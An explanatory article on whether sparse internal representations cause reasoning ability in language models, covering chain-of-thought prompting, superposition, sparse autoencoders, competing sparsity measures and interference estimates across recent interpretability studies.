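# Does sparsity of internal representations cause reasoning ability in language models?

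## What is the claim that sparse representations produce reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting leads the model to write out intermediate steps, the chain of thought, before its answer, which often improves its performance on arithmetic and logic problems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, have looked for internal changes that accompany this improvement, and one candidate is sparsity. An internal representation is sparse when a few of its components carry most of the activity and the rest are near zero. Some researchers have found that a model's activity becomes sparser under CoT prompting, and have suggested that how the model allocates this sparse activity helps explain why it reasons better.

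Whether sparse representations produce reasoning depends on what is sparse and what counts as reasoning, so it helps to start with the example of a model doing a small sum.

### A word problem inside a transformer

Suppose a baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20. Finding how many are left takes two operations, 3 × 12 = 36 and then 36 − 20 = 16, and the second needs the result of the first.

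Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, uses 2,560 numbers per token and has 32 layers. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer computes an update and adds it to these numbers, so the hidden state at any layer is the original list plus all the updates so far. This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information.

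Two kinds of block compute the updates. An attention block moves information between tokens. At the last token of the problem, where the answer must begin, the hidden state has no information about the 12 or the 20 until attention moves it there. A feedforward block works on each token separately. It expands the hidden state into a wider inner layer (10,240 numbers in Pythia-2.8B), applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and reduces the result back to 2,560 numbers. Each coordinate of the inner layer is called a neuron.

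Many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activity that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or the computation, such as "the total so far is 36" or "subtract next". A direction can mix many coordinates in fixed proportions, so it need not line up with any single neuron. A basis is the set of directions used to describe a hidden state, and the same hidden state can look sparse in one basis and dense in another.

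A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of human text plausibly has to keep track of many more properties than that. Superposition is a proposed solution in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis about large language models, and it has recently been challenged. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated, from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, taken separately) have one main function. Cammarata also denies that superposition caused the mixed neurons in early models, in a passage quoted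 in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay sets too loose a standard for a neuron with a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The dispute affects whether the number of active neurons is a meaningful measure in a study of sparsity.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that researchers train to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the hidden state *h* into a list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder *D* rebuilds the hidden state from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

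‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, and λ sets its weight. The researchers therefore partly create the sparsity of *z* themselves by training with this penalty. As Barez and colleagues point out, having few active features does not make the model's hidden state itself sparse. Five features can easily add up to a hidden state in which all 2,560 coordinates are well away from zero.

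In the rolls example, a model that has to answer at once must do both operations in a single pass through the layers. With a chain of thought, it first writes "3 × 12 = 36" and can then attend to the 36 in the text. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) found that, in controlled arithmetic tasks, models had not worked out an answer by the time they had read the question, and computed the partial results while writing the chain. Answering directly is possible, but seems to require a large model. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) found that, without writing down the steps, models of around 7 billion parameters with no special training could hardly solve multi-step sums, while a 72-billion-parameter model got more than half of the five-step problems right.

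The benefit of CoT can already be explained without sparsity, because the written text stores intermediate results. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) also treats the written tokens as an external memory, but it adds that associative shortcuts run in parallel with the steps and that some written reasoning only rationalises an answer after the fact. Anyone who claims that sparsity produces reasoning has to show that it contributes something beyond this.

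Attempts to do this often use three techniques. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from hidden states, for instance to test whether the number 36 can be recovered at layer 20. Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal activity in one run with activity from another, such as a run with 4 trays instead of 3, to see whether the answer shifts from 16 towards 28. Ablation removes or suppresses a component's activity to see what the model can no longer do.

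### Where the hypothesis comes from

The suggestion that sparsity might explain reasoning performance comes from *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), which the three Leiden University researchers first released in 2025. They mainly asked whether the steps a model writes reflect its actual internal process. They compared Pythia-2.8B with Pythia-70M, a model forty times smaller, and found sparser activity under CoT prompting in both, especially in the larger model. In the larger model, they also found that some SAE features involved a handful of neurons and others a great many. (They use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream, a looser sense than the one above.) They called this combination of overall sparsity and wide variation between features "structured sparsity".

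Chen and colleagues state the hypothesis in two sentences of their paper's appendix. They write that under CoT prompting the large model "appears to allocate representational resources more strategically", and that the growing divergence between features "may underlie the superior performance of 2.8B on multi-step reasoning tasks".

The words "appears" and "may" make the claim tentative, and it is also narrower than a quick reading suggests. It attributes better performance to the unevenness among features, with low overall activity as background. The comparison is between a large model and a small one. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers to the small model's 6 and hidden states five times as wide, so it could be better at arithmetic for many other reasons. Even if the claim is true, it does not explain why a chain of thought helps any given model.

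The strength of the wording also varies between versions. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, Chen (2025) uses the same "may underlie" in the results, but writes in the conclusion that the structured allocation "likely underpins" the model's success in complex reasoning. The version that Chen and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 keeps the phrase "structured sparsity" and the idea that CoT encourages "semantic resource allocation", but omits the sentence about performance and refers readers to the earlier release for the appendix. In every version, the idea is the researchers' interpretation of a pattern they noticed, and they did not set up an experiment to test it.

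### Three claims that are easy to run together

Talk of sparsity "explaining" reasoning can mean any of the following, and the numbers will stay attached to them throughout.

(1) Sparsity accompanies reasoning.

(2) Particular sparse features contribute to reasoning.

(3) The degree or arrangement of sparsity itself contributes to reasoning.

Claim (1) is about correlation. It predicts that the hidden states for the problem about the rolls will be sparser with written steps than without them, and perhaps also sparser when the answer is right. Such a correlation could have many causes. For example, a prompt that elicits reasoning is usually longer than a plain one and contains different words, and either difference might change the activity. Also, according to *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), harder inputs produce sparser representations in a model's last layer. One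 would expect a model to fail more often on harder inputs, so a sparser hidden state cannot simply be a sign that the model is reasoning well.

Claim (2) predicts that interventions on the right features will change the outcome. Suppose an SAE finds a feature that is active when the running total is 36. Suppressing it should make the answer 16 less likely, and inserting it into a run without written steps should make 16 more likely. Claim (1) doesn't imply this, because activity could become sparser while the few features still active respond only to the look of a worked solution, such as its equals signs and its "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this concern in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They identified candidate reasoning features by contrasting reasoning text with other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer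 and dataset. Inserting a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates.

The title question is about claim (3), which predicts that changing only how concentrated the information in the hidden states is, while keeping the information itself the same, will change the quality of the reasoning. Good evidence for claim (2) does not establish this. For example, if replacing the feature for 36 with a feature for 48 changed the answer from 16 to 28, that would be excellent evidence that the feature matters to the calculation. But the same number of features would be active before and after the swap, so the experiment would not test the effect of sparsity. The feature helps because it carries the right value, and a model that spread that value across every coordinate might subtract just as well.

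Claim (3) could also be true even if a comparison of prompts showed no difference in sparsity, because a model might depend on sparse activity all the time, whether it is reasoning or reciting. The hypothesis of Chen and colleagues is a version of claim (3) that emphasizes arrangement, but the evidence they had bore on claims (1) and (2).

### Other things that can be sparse

All three claims are about how sparse a model's activity is, which varies from one input to the next. Researchers also use "sparsity" for several properties of models that have little to do with sparse activity.

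A model's weights are the parameters it learns in training, which then stay fixed whatever the input. The weights are sparse when most of them are zero. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a training method that keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, in extreme cases leaving fewer than 1%. The computations became much easier to trace, but performance generally got worse at a given model size. Attention is sparse when each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, draws on only a few earlier tokens. The survey also covers work in which researchers fine-tuned a trained language model towards sparse attention and kept its performance close to the original.

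Sparsity can also describe the change that training makes to a model. The change is sparse if training, such as training meant to improve reasoning, alters only a small share of the parameters. The model's weights and activity may still be as dense as before.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are closer to the topic because part of their activity is sparse by design. Each token passes through only a few of many feedforward blocks. But the designers fix how many blocks each token uses, and that number is usually the same whether the text is a recipe or a proof.

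These are not interchangeable. A network can have no zero weights and still have only fifty of its 10,240 neurons noticeably active at the last token of the problem about the rolls. A result about pruned weights or selective attention provides little evidence about claim (3) unless someone has also measured how the activity changed.

### What "reasoning ability" means in these studies

The studies use simple measures of reasoning. The tasks are mostly problems with several steps and a checkable answer, often taken from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems like the one about the baker. Some researchers report accuracy, the share of the model's final answers that are correct. Others, including Chen and colleagues, report the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

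Log-probability can improve without any change in accuracy. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, 16, a probability of 1%, and some intervention raises it to 3%. The log-probability goes up by about 1.1, which would be a clear effect if it happened across many problems. But if the model still gives 18 a probability of 40%, it will keep answering 18, and its accuracy won't change. Log-probability is more sensitive, which makes it useful for small models that rarely get the answer right, but a gain in it is weaker evidence of an ability than a gain in accuracy. Both measures assess only the final answer, so they don't detect when a model reaches a correct answer through incorrect steps, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge sometimes happens.

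## How is sparsity measured, and do the measures agree?

Sparsity has several measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of hidden states in opposite orders. Most take one hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers, and return a single score for how concentrated it is. Others count active neurons or SAE features, or describe a whole collection of hidden states.

### Measures of a single hidden state

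The simplest measure is the share of coordinates that are close to zero. Chen and colleagues choose a small threshold ε, count the coordinates larger than ε in absolute value across all *T* tokens of a text, and compute

sparsity = 1 − (number of coordinates with |*x*| > ε) / (*T* × *d*)

A result of 0.9 means that 90% of the coordinates are within ε of zero.

Top-k energy, the main measure in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, does without a threshold. It is the share of the vector's squared length that its largest *k* percent of coordinates hold:

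top-k energy = (sum of *hᵢ*² over the largest *k*% of coordinates) / (sum of *hᵢ*² over all coordinates)

A higher top-*k*% energy means a sparser vector. The lowest possible value is about *k* percent, when all coordinates are the same size. If the coordinates were random draws from a bell curve, the largest 10% would hold about 44% of the energy, so a vector with a top-10% energy of 50% is only slightly more concentrated than noise.

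Hoyer sparsity compares two ways of measuring a vector's length. One, ‖*h*‖₁, adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, and the other, ‖*h*‖₂, is the square root of the sum of their squares:

Hoyer sparsity = (√*d* − ‖*h*‖₁/‖*h*‖₂) / (√*d* − 1)

Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all coordinates are the same size and 1 when only one of them is nonzero. *Farther the Shift* reports it as a check on top-k energy, along with a measure called effective rank.

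Effective rank needs more care, because researchers use the name for two different quantities. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in 2007 as a property of a matrix. One stacks many activation vectors as the rows of a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the strength of the rows along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares *pᵢ*, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

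If the rows extend equally along *r* directions and no others, the effective rank is *r*. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) cite this definition in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. They divide the effective rank of a model's activations on Winogrande, a set of commonsense questions, by the number of dimensions.

*Farther the Shift*, by contrast, computes an effective rank for each problem from its last hidden state alone. The matrix formula would give 1 for every problem, because a matrix with one row has only one singular value. The paper presumably puts each coordinate's share of the energy, *hᵢ*²/‖*h*‖₂², or something similar, into the same formula, which would give an effective number of active coordinates.

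Hidden states with fewer active coordinates can have a higher effective rank. Suppose four inputs produce the hidden states (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Each has only one active coordinate, but their effective rank is 4, the maximum. If all four inputs produce (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) instead, each hidden state has four active coordinates, and the effective rank is 1. A low effective rank therefore means that the activations share a few directions, but each activation may still be dense.

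The table below applies the single-vector measures to six small examples. The threshold is 0.3, and *k* is 25%, so only the largest coordinate counts towards the top-k energy. The last column applies the effective-rank formula to shares of energy.

| Hidden state | Share below 0.3 | Top-25% energy | Hoyer sparsity | Effective number of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 75% | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
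| (8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0% | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| (2, 1, 1, 1) | 0% | 0.57 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |

In the third and fourth rows, the measures disagree for a reason unrelated to thresholds. The vector (2, 1, 1, 1) is sparser than (1, 1, 0, 0) by top-25% energy but much denser by Hoyer sparsity. Top-50% energy agrees with Hoyer, at 0.71 against 1, which is a good reason to report several values of *k*, as *Farther the Shift* does.

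### Scale and very large coordinates

The second vector in the table is the first one doubled. Doubling leaves the three scale-free measures unchanged but lowers the share of coordinates below the threshold from 75% to 0%. A threshold measure can therefore rise when activations get smaller but no sparser, as it would if a CoT prompt merely halved every number in the hidden state.

Halving a hidden state might make no difference to the next step of the computation, because current transformers rescale the state to a standard size before each block processes it. The dependence on scale also affects comparisons between models. More coordinates would typically fall below a threshold of 0.3 in a model whose coordinates are usually around 0.5 than in one whose coordinates are usually around 5. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the average length of the hidden states alongside the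 sparsity, or by setting ε as a fraction of that length.

Energy measures have a different weakness. They square each coordinate, so a single large one can dominate the result. Take a hidden state of 2,560 coordinates in which one equals 100 and the others equal 1. Its top-10% energy is 0.82, nearly all of it from the large coordinate. If that coordinate grows to 200 and the others stay at 1, the top-10% energy rises to 0.95. Hoyer sparsity also rises, from 0.54 to 0.75. The share of coordinates below 0.3 is zero in both cases.

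Trained transformers have a handful of activation values, often at the first token of a text, that can be thousands of times larger than the typical one. Interpretability researchers call these massive activations. A rise in top-k energy could mean that the model has concentrated its activity on a small set of useful coordinates, or that one massive activation grew. Recomputing the measure without the few largest coordinates would help distinguish the two.

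### The choice of basis

The last two rows of the table describe the same vector in two bases. Rotating the axes turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and loses no information, because the rotation can be undone. But the top-25% energy falls from 1 to 0.25, and Hoyer sparsity falls from its maximum to its minimum. The effective rank of a set of hidden states would not change, because it depends on the directions they span and not on the axes used to describe them.

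This matters because the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. One could rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same outputs, with minor changes to the rescaling step. The feedforward block, however, applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating its inner layer before that step would change the computation. Training does make some residual stream coordinates distinctive, since massive activations tend to appear in particular ones, but anyone who interprets the coordinates still needs evidence that they are meaningful.

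Chen and colleagues and *Farther the Shift* both measure sparsity in residual-stream coordinates. *Farther the Shift* interprets a more concentrated hidden state as the model using "a more concentrated set of features". This interpretation requires features to line up at least roughly with coordinates, but in a model with four coordinates, four orthogonal features could each be spread evenly over all four. The paper's measures move together in nearly all of its comparisons, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one formula. But the measures are all computed from the same coordinates, and a rotation would affect all of them, so their agreement is not evidence that the basis is the right one.

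The same difficulty affects the "structured sparsity" of Chen and colleagues, which includes the finding that features vary widely in how many residual-stream coordinates they involve. A feature along one axis involves one coordinate, but after a rotation it may involve all of them. The variation might therefore reflect how the features happen to be oriented relative to the axes more than how the model allocates its resources.

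### Counting active neurons

Counting active neurons avoids the arbitrary axes, and it was easy in older networks. Many of them used a nonlinear function called ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero, so researchers could count the neurons with nonzero outputs. Szatkowski and colleagues point out that current models mostly use smoother functions (SiLU or GELU), which produce many small values but no exact zeros.

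Most current models also have gated feedforward blocks, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. For an input *x*, the block computes

*W*_d [(*W*_u *x*) ⊙ σ(*W*_g *x*)]

where the three *W*s are weight matrices, σ is the smooth function and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A positive activation can come from two positive numbers or two negative ones. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, note, there are four possible sign combinations, and in some cases they have quite different functions. A tally of neurons with positive activations would mix some of these together and miss others.

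Szatkowski and colleagues use a "top-p" rule instead of looking for zeros. They keep the smallest set of entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction *p* of the total, set the rest to zero, and call the share of zeros the sparsity. For the vector (4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), whose absolute values add up to 4.6, *p* = 0.8 keeps one entry and gives 75% sparsity, while *p* = 0.9 keeps two and gives 50%. To avoid choosing *p* arbitrarily, they run the model at many values of *p* and find its critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which it retains at least 99% of its original performance.

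Engineers can use critical sparsity to estimate how much computation they could skip, but it is an awkward measure for testing whether sparsity improves reasoning. Its definition includes task performance, so it measures how much activity a model can lose, which may differ from how concentrated the activity was to begin with. Results also depend on which activations are measured. Szatkowski and colleagues could remove more from the products inside a gated block than from the block's inputs.

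*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay from the same company, reports a similar test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an MoE model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss, a measure of how far off its next-token predictions are, by only 2.9%. The 92.2% figure excludes the shared expert, a feedforward block that every token passes through. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, compared with 7.8% in the original test.

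inneratom-ai then held the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model is sparser by one standard and has twenty times as many neurons at work by the other.

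This ambiguity matters for the hypothesis of Chen and colleagues, which concerns a difference between a small model and a large one. Pythia-70M has about 12,000 neurons across all layers, and Pythia-2.8B has about 328,000. If 10% of the neurons were active in the small model and 5% in the large one, the large model would be twice as sparse but have about 13 times as many active neurons. Anyone arguing that sparsity reduces interference between features would have to specify whether the share or the number of active neurons matters.

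### Counting active SAE features

With an SAE, researchers can measure sparsity by counting the nonzero entries of the feature list *z*, a number usually written ‖*z*‖₀. Unlike top-k energy, this count depends on directions the SAE has learned rather than on the axes of the residual stream, so it varies with how the SAE was trained. A larger penalty λ leaves fewer features active and usually makes the reconstruction worse, so a low count means little without the reconstruction error.

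One common variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* strongest features for each token. This *K* is a number of features, unrelated to the percentage in top-k energy. If *K* is 32, the count is 32 whether the text is a recipe or a proof, so it cannot show that reasoning makes a representation sparser. One could still check whether a few of the 32 features hold most of the strength, or whether the reconstruction gets worse.

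Chen and colleagues used SAEs with a sparsity penalty, so the number of active features could vary. But they trained separate SAEs on activations from CoT prompts and from plain prompts, so a difference in the number of active features could come from the model or from the SAEs. Running a single SAE, trained on both kinds of text, over both sets of hidden states would rule out the second explanation.

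### Are neurons meaningful units?

A count of neurons or features helps show how a model represents a problem only if each unit has some meaning of its own. The usual view has been that individual neurons don't. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) states that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. Superposition is the standard explanation, although the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons would also look mixed if the features were orthogonal but not aligned with individual neurons.

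Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), the essay behind the 90% estimate, disputes that view. It classifies about 7% of neuron poles as having two related jobs and 2% to 4% as not yet understood. Cammarata argues that much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that take on related jobs during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". In a footnote, Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

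That dependence makes it hard to say how much has changed. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. thezvi warns against treating the jump from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison. In the Hindustan Times report, Neel Nanda worries that explaining some of what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing a complete account.

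In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work mostly described the texts that activate it. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. It adds the token "John" in both cases, although the texts that activate it look like an arbitrary mixture. It does so through negative activations, so a count of positive activations would leave it out.

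This result is more useful for measuring sparsity than the 90% figure. When counting the neurons active on one token, it doesn't matter much whether a neuron has other functions elsewhere, as long as it serves only one on that token. The count would still not equal the number of active concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so several active neurons may contribute to the same piece of knowledge.

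Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can give as sparse a description as SAE features. They used the activations inside the feedforward block, whereas earlier comparisons used the block's outputs, which are in the coordinates of the residual stream, and so in effect tested a different basis. Tigges and colleagues, who also favour neurons, accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed. inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in two MoE models came from how the models sort tokens among experts. Neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method did the sorting.

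If the case for neurons holds up, a study could count active neurons with and without a chain of thought and interpret the result fairly directly. The measurements by Chen and colleagues and in *Farther the Shift* still couldn't be interpreted this way, because they use the coordinates of the residual stream, which are not neurons in this sense. They show that activity is more concentrated along particular axes. Testing whether the model also uses fewer features would require a measurement in a basis where the features are known.

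## Why might sparse representations help a model reason?

The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis is that a model can read each feature more accurately when fewer features are active at once, because under superposition each active feature interferes with reading the others. This argument concerns the number of active features, regardless of which coordinates they use.

### Interference between features

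Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data in which they controlled how often each feature was active. One network had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, in directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active together, so their overlap caused less error than dropping them would have.

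The size of the disturbance follows from a short calculation. Suppose a hidden state *h* is the sum of *k* active features, each with strength 1 and its own direction *w* of length 1 in *d* dimensions. The next block reads feature *j* by taking the dot product of *h* with *w*ⱼ:

*w*ⱼ · *h* = 1 + Σ (*w*ⱼ · *wᵢ*), summed over the other *k* − 1 active features

The 1 is the signal and the sum is interference. If the directions are random, each dot product averages zero and its square averages 1/*d*. If the dot products are also uncorrelated, their variances add up to (*k* − 1)/*d*, and the typical size of the interference is

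√((*k* − 1)/*d*) ≈ √(*k*/*d*)

For a hidden state with 2,560 dimensions, like those of Pythia-2.8B, this gives about 0.09 with 20 active features and 0.28 with 200.

Interference therefore depends mainly on the number of active features relative to the width of the hidden state, and much less on the number of stored features. According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the overlap between random directions grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so going from 100,000 stored features to 10 million raises it by only about 18%. In Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, 20 active features would produce interference of about 0.20, more than twice the figure for the larger model. The larger model could therefore reason more reliably even if both had the same number of active features.

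### From noise to wrong answers

Suppose a block treats a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5, halfway between absent and present, and the interference follows a bell curve. The table shows how often a single reading would be wrong in 2,560 dimensions, and how often a 20-step chain would have no wrong readings if each step depended on one reading.

| Active features | Typical interference | Chance of a wrong reading | All 20 steps correct |
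|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | about 1 in 130 million | almost always |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.02% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.28 | 3.7% | 47% |

The last column is (1 − *p*)²⁰, where *p* is the chance of a wrong reading. It assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the answer wrong. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) uses a bound that doesn't need independence. The chance of at least one error in a chain is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For ten steps with a 3.7% chance of error each, the bound is 37%, while the chance is 31% if the errors are independent.

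A real reasoning step often has to combine features, such as "the total so far is 36" and "subtract next". Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many dimensions a single layer needs to detect every such pair among *m* stored features, again with random directions. When the number of active features, *k*, is very small compared with *m*, the layer needs between 2*k* ln *m* and 16*k* ln *m* dimensions, depending on how well the thresholds are tuned and how strictly errors are ruled out. Ten times as many active features would therefore need roughly ten times as many dimensions.

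CoT might reduce *k*, because a model that writes out its steps can leave some of the numbers in the text until it uses them. Sparsity would then contribute to the benefit of CoT, although these few numbers may be only a small part of what is active in a hidden state.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

Random directions are a convenient assumption, and the actual interference could be higher or lower than they imply. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives the worst case, in which every unwanted term has the same sign and the interference grows in proportion to *k*. With 200 active features and a typical overlap of 0.02, it would reach about 3.9, nearly four times the signal. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that the interference reinforces the signal. Features for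 "subtraction" and "how many are left" probably occur together in word problems, so their overlap might do no harm.

The estimate also assumes a linear reading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a nonlinear reading does better. Three features point in directions 120° apart in a plane. If only one is active, the readings of the other two are negative, and a ReLU removes this interference by setting them to zero. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and the hidden state is the same as if none were. Nonlinearity can remove a lot of interference, but in this example it works only when few features are active.

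The width a model needs to represent extra active features also depends on how those features are read. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map guaranteed to read every combination of *k* active features needs a width that grows nearly as *k*², while methods that search for the sparsest explanation of a hidden state can work with a width roughly proportional to *k*. Going from 20 to 200 active features would therefore take about 100 times the width with the linear map and about ten times with the sparse search.

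The survival figures for 20 steps are probably too low for a written chain of reasoning. Once the model has written "36", the next step can work from that token, and interference too weak to change the token doesn't affect the text. The model can also reread the problem or correct itself, and several features may carry the same information. If Cammarata is right that superposition plays a smaller part than researchers had thought, there may be less interference in the first place.

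Even if the estimate is right, the existing measurements don't test it directly, because top-k energy depends on the choice of axes while interference doesn't. A rise in top-k energy under chain-of-thought prompting therefore doesn't show that interference fell.

### Simpler steps

Another argument is based on the structure of the task. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies parity problems, in which the model is given a list of bits and must predict whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd. If the secret positions are the first, second and fourth, and they hold 0, 1 and 1, the answer is 0 because the number of ones is even. Knowing any two of the three bits gives no clue to the answer, so finding only some of the secret positions doesn't improve the model's predictions during training.

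A chain of thought writes the running result after each secret bit, such as 0, then 1, then 0. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit. Wen and colleagues call this sparse dependence, and they proved that it can greatly reduce the number of examples needed for learning. A simplified one-layer transformer can represent the answer without a chain, but with limited memory and few passes through the data, the number of examples it needs to learn to do so grows exponentially with the number of secret bits. With the chain, the number grows almost in proportion to the length of the input. In experiments with 100 input bits, a one-layer model without a chain failed to learn the task within 10 million examples when there were four or more secret bits. With a chain, it succeeded at every size tested, from 20 secret bits to 100.

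The trained model's attention also became sparse, with each step attending almost entirely to the one bit it needed. But this does not require sparse hidden states. In the theoretical model, every coordinate of a token's initial vector is either 1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, which makes the vector as dense as possible by top-k energy or Hoyer sparsity. Sparse attention could still be indirectly linked to sparse hidden states, because attending to one token avoids mixing in the features of many others. Wen and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

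They did check attention on GSM8K and found it sparser in Qwen2-7B when the text included a worked solution than when it gave only the answer. But their measure is the lowest attention entropy at any token, so text with a worked solution has more chances to score low simply because it is longer. In a second comparison, which avoids this problem by using the same worked solutions for both models, a version of Qwen2-7B with further training on mathematics had sparser attention than the original.

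Nadgir and colleagues give a different reason why smaller steps help. They treat answering as a choice among *N* options and argue that the error grows as *N*^(2/*d*), where *d* is now the intrinsic dimension of the input, roughly the number of independent ways inputs can vary. If *d* = 4, one choice among 10,000 options gives an error bound of 100 in arbitrary units, while four successive choices among ten give about 12.6. Splitting a small task can increase the bound. One choice among four options gives 2, while two choices between two options give 2.8. To estimate *d*, they counted the principal components that account for 80% of the variation in Qwen3-32B's next-token scores. The number stayed fairly constant as the solution got longer, and was similar when the model answered directly. In this account, CoT can help without simplifying the model's internal state.

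### Reasoning chains that are easier to learn

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also use the term "intrinsic dimension", but for the smallest number of trainable parameters a model needs to learn a task to a set accuracy. They prepared 14 versions of the solutions to the GSM8K training problems, including bare answers, short explanations, long chains and Python programs. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They varied the size of this addition to find the smallest one that brought training accuracy above a common threshold, 63% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

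For that model, Python programs run by an interpreter needed about 1.5 million trainable parameters, ordinary chains from a larger Gemma model about 2 million, and bare answers about 5.2 billion. Styles that needed fewer parameters also led to higher accuracy on test problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.75 in the 1-billion-parameter one. Chain length predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.24. When half of the short explanations led to wrong answers, the number of parameters needed rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion.

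Part of this correlation may come from the method. Every style had to reach the same training accuracy, so a style that the model learns badly will need many added parameters and will probably also do badly on the test. On a set of puzzles that included rotating coloured cubes and continuing number sequences, answers without reasoning needed the fewest parameters and gave the best results, so the pattern isn't simply that more reasoning is better.

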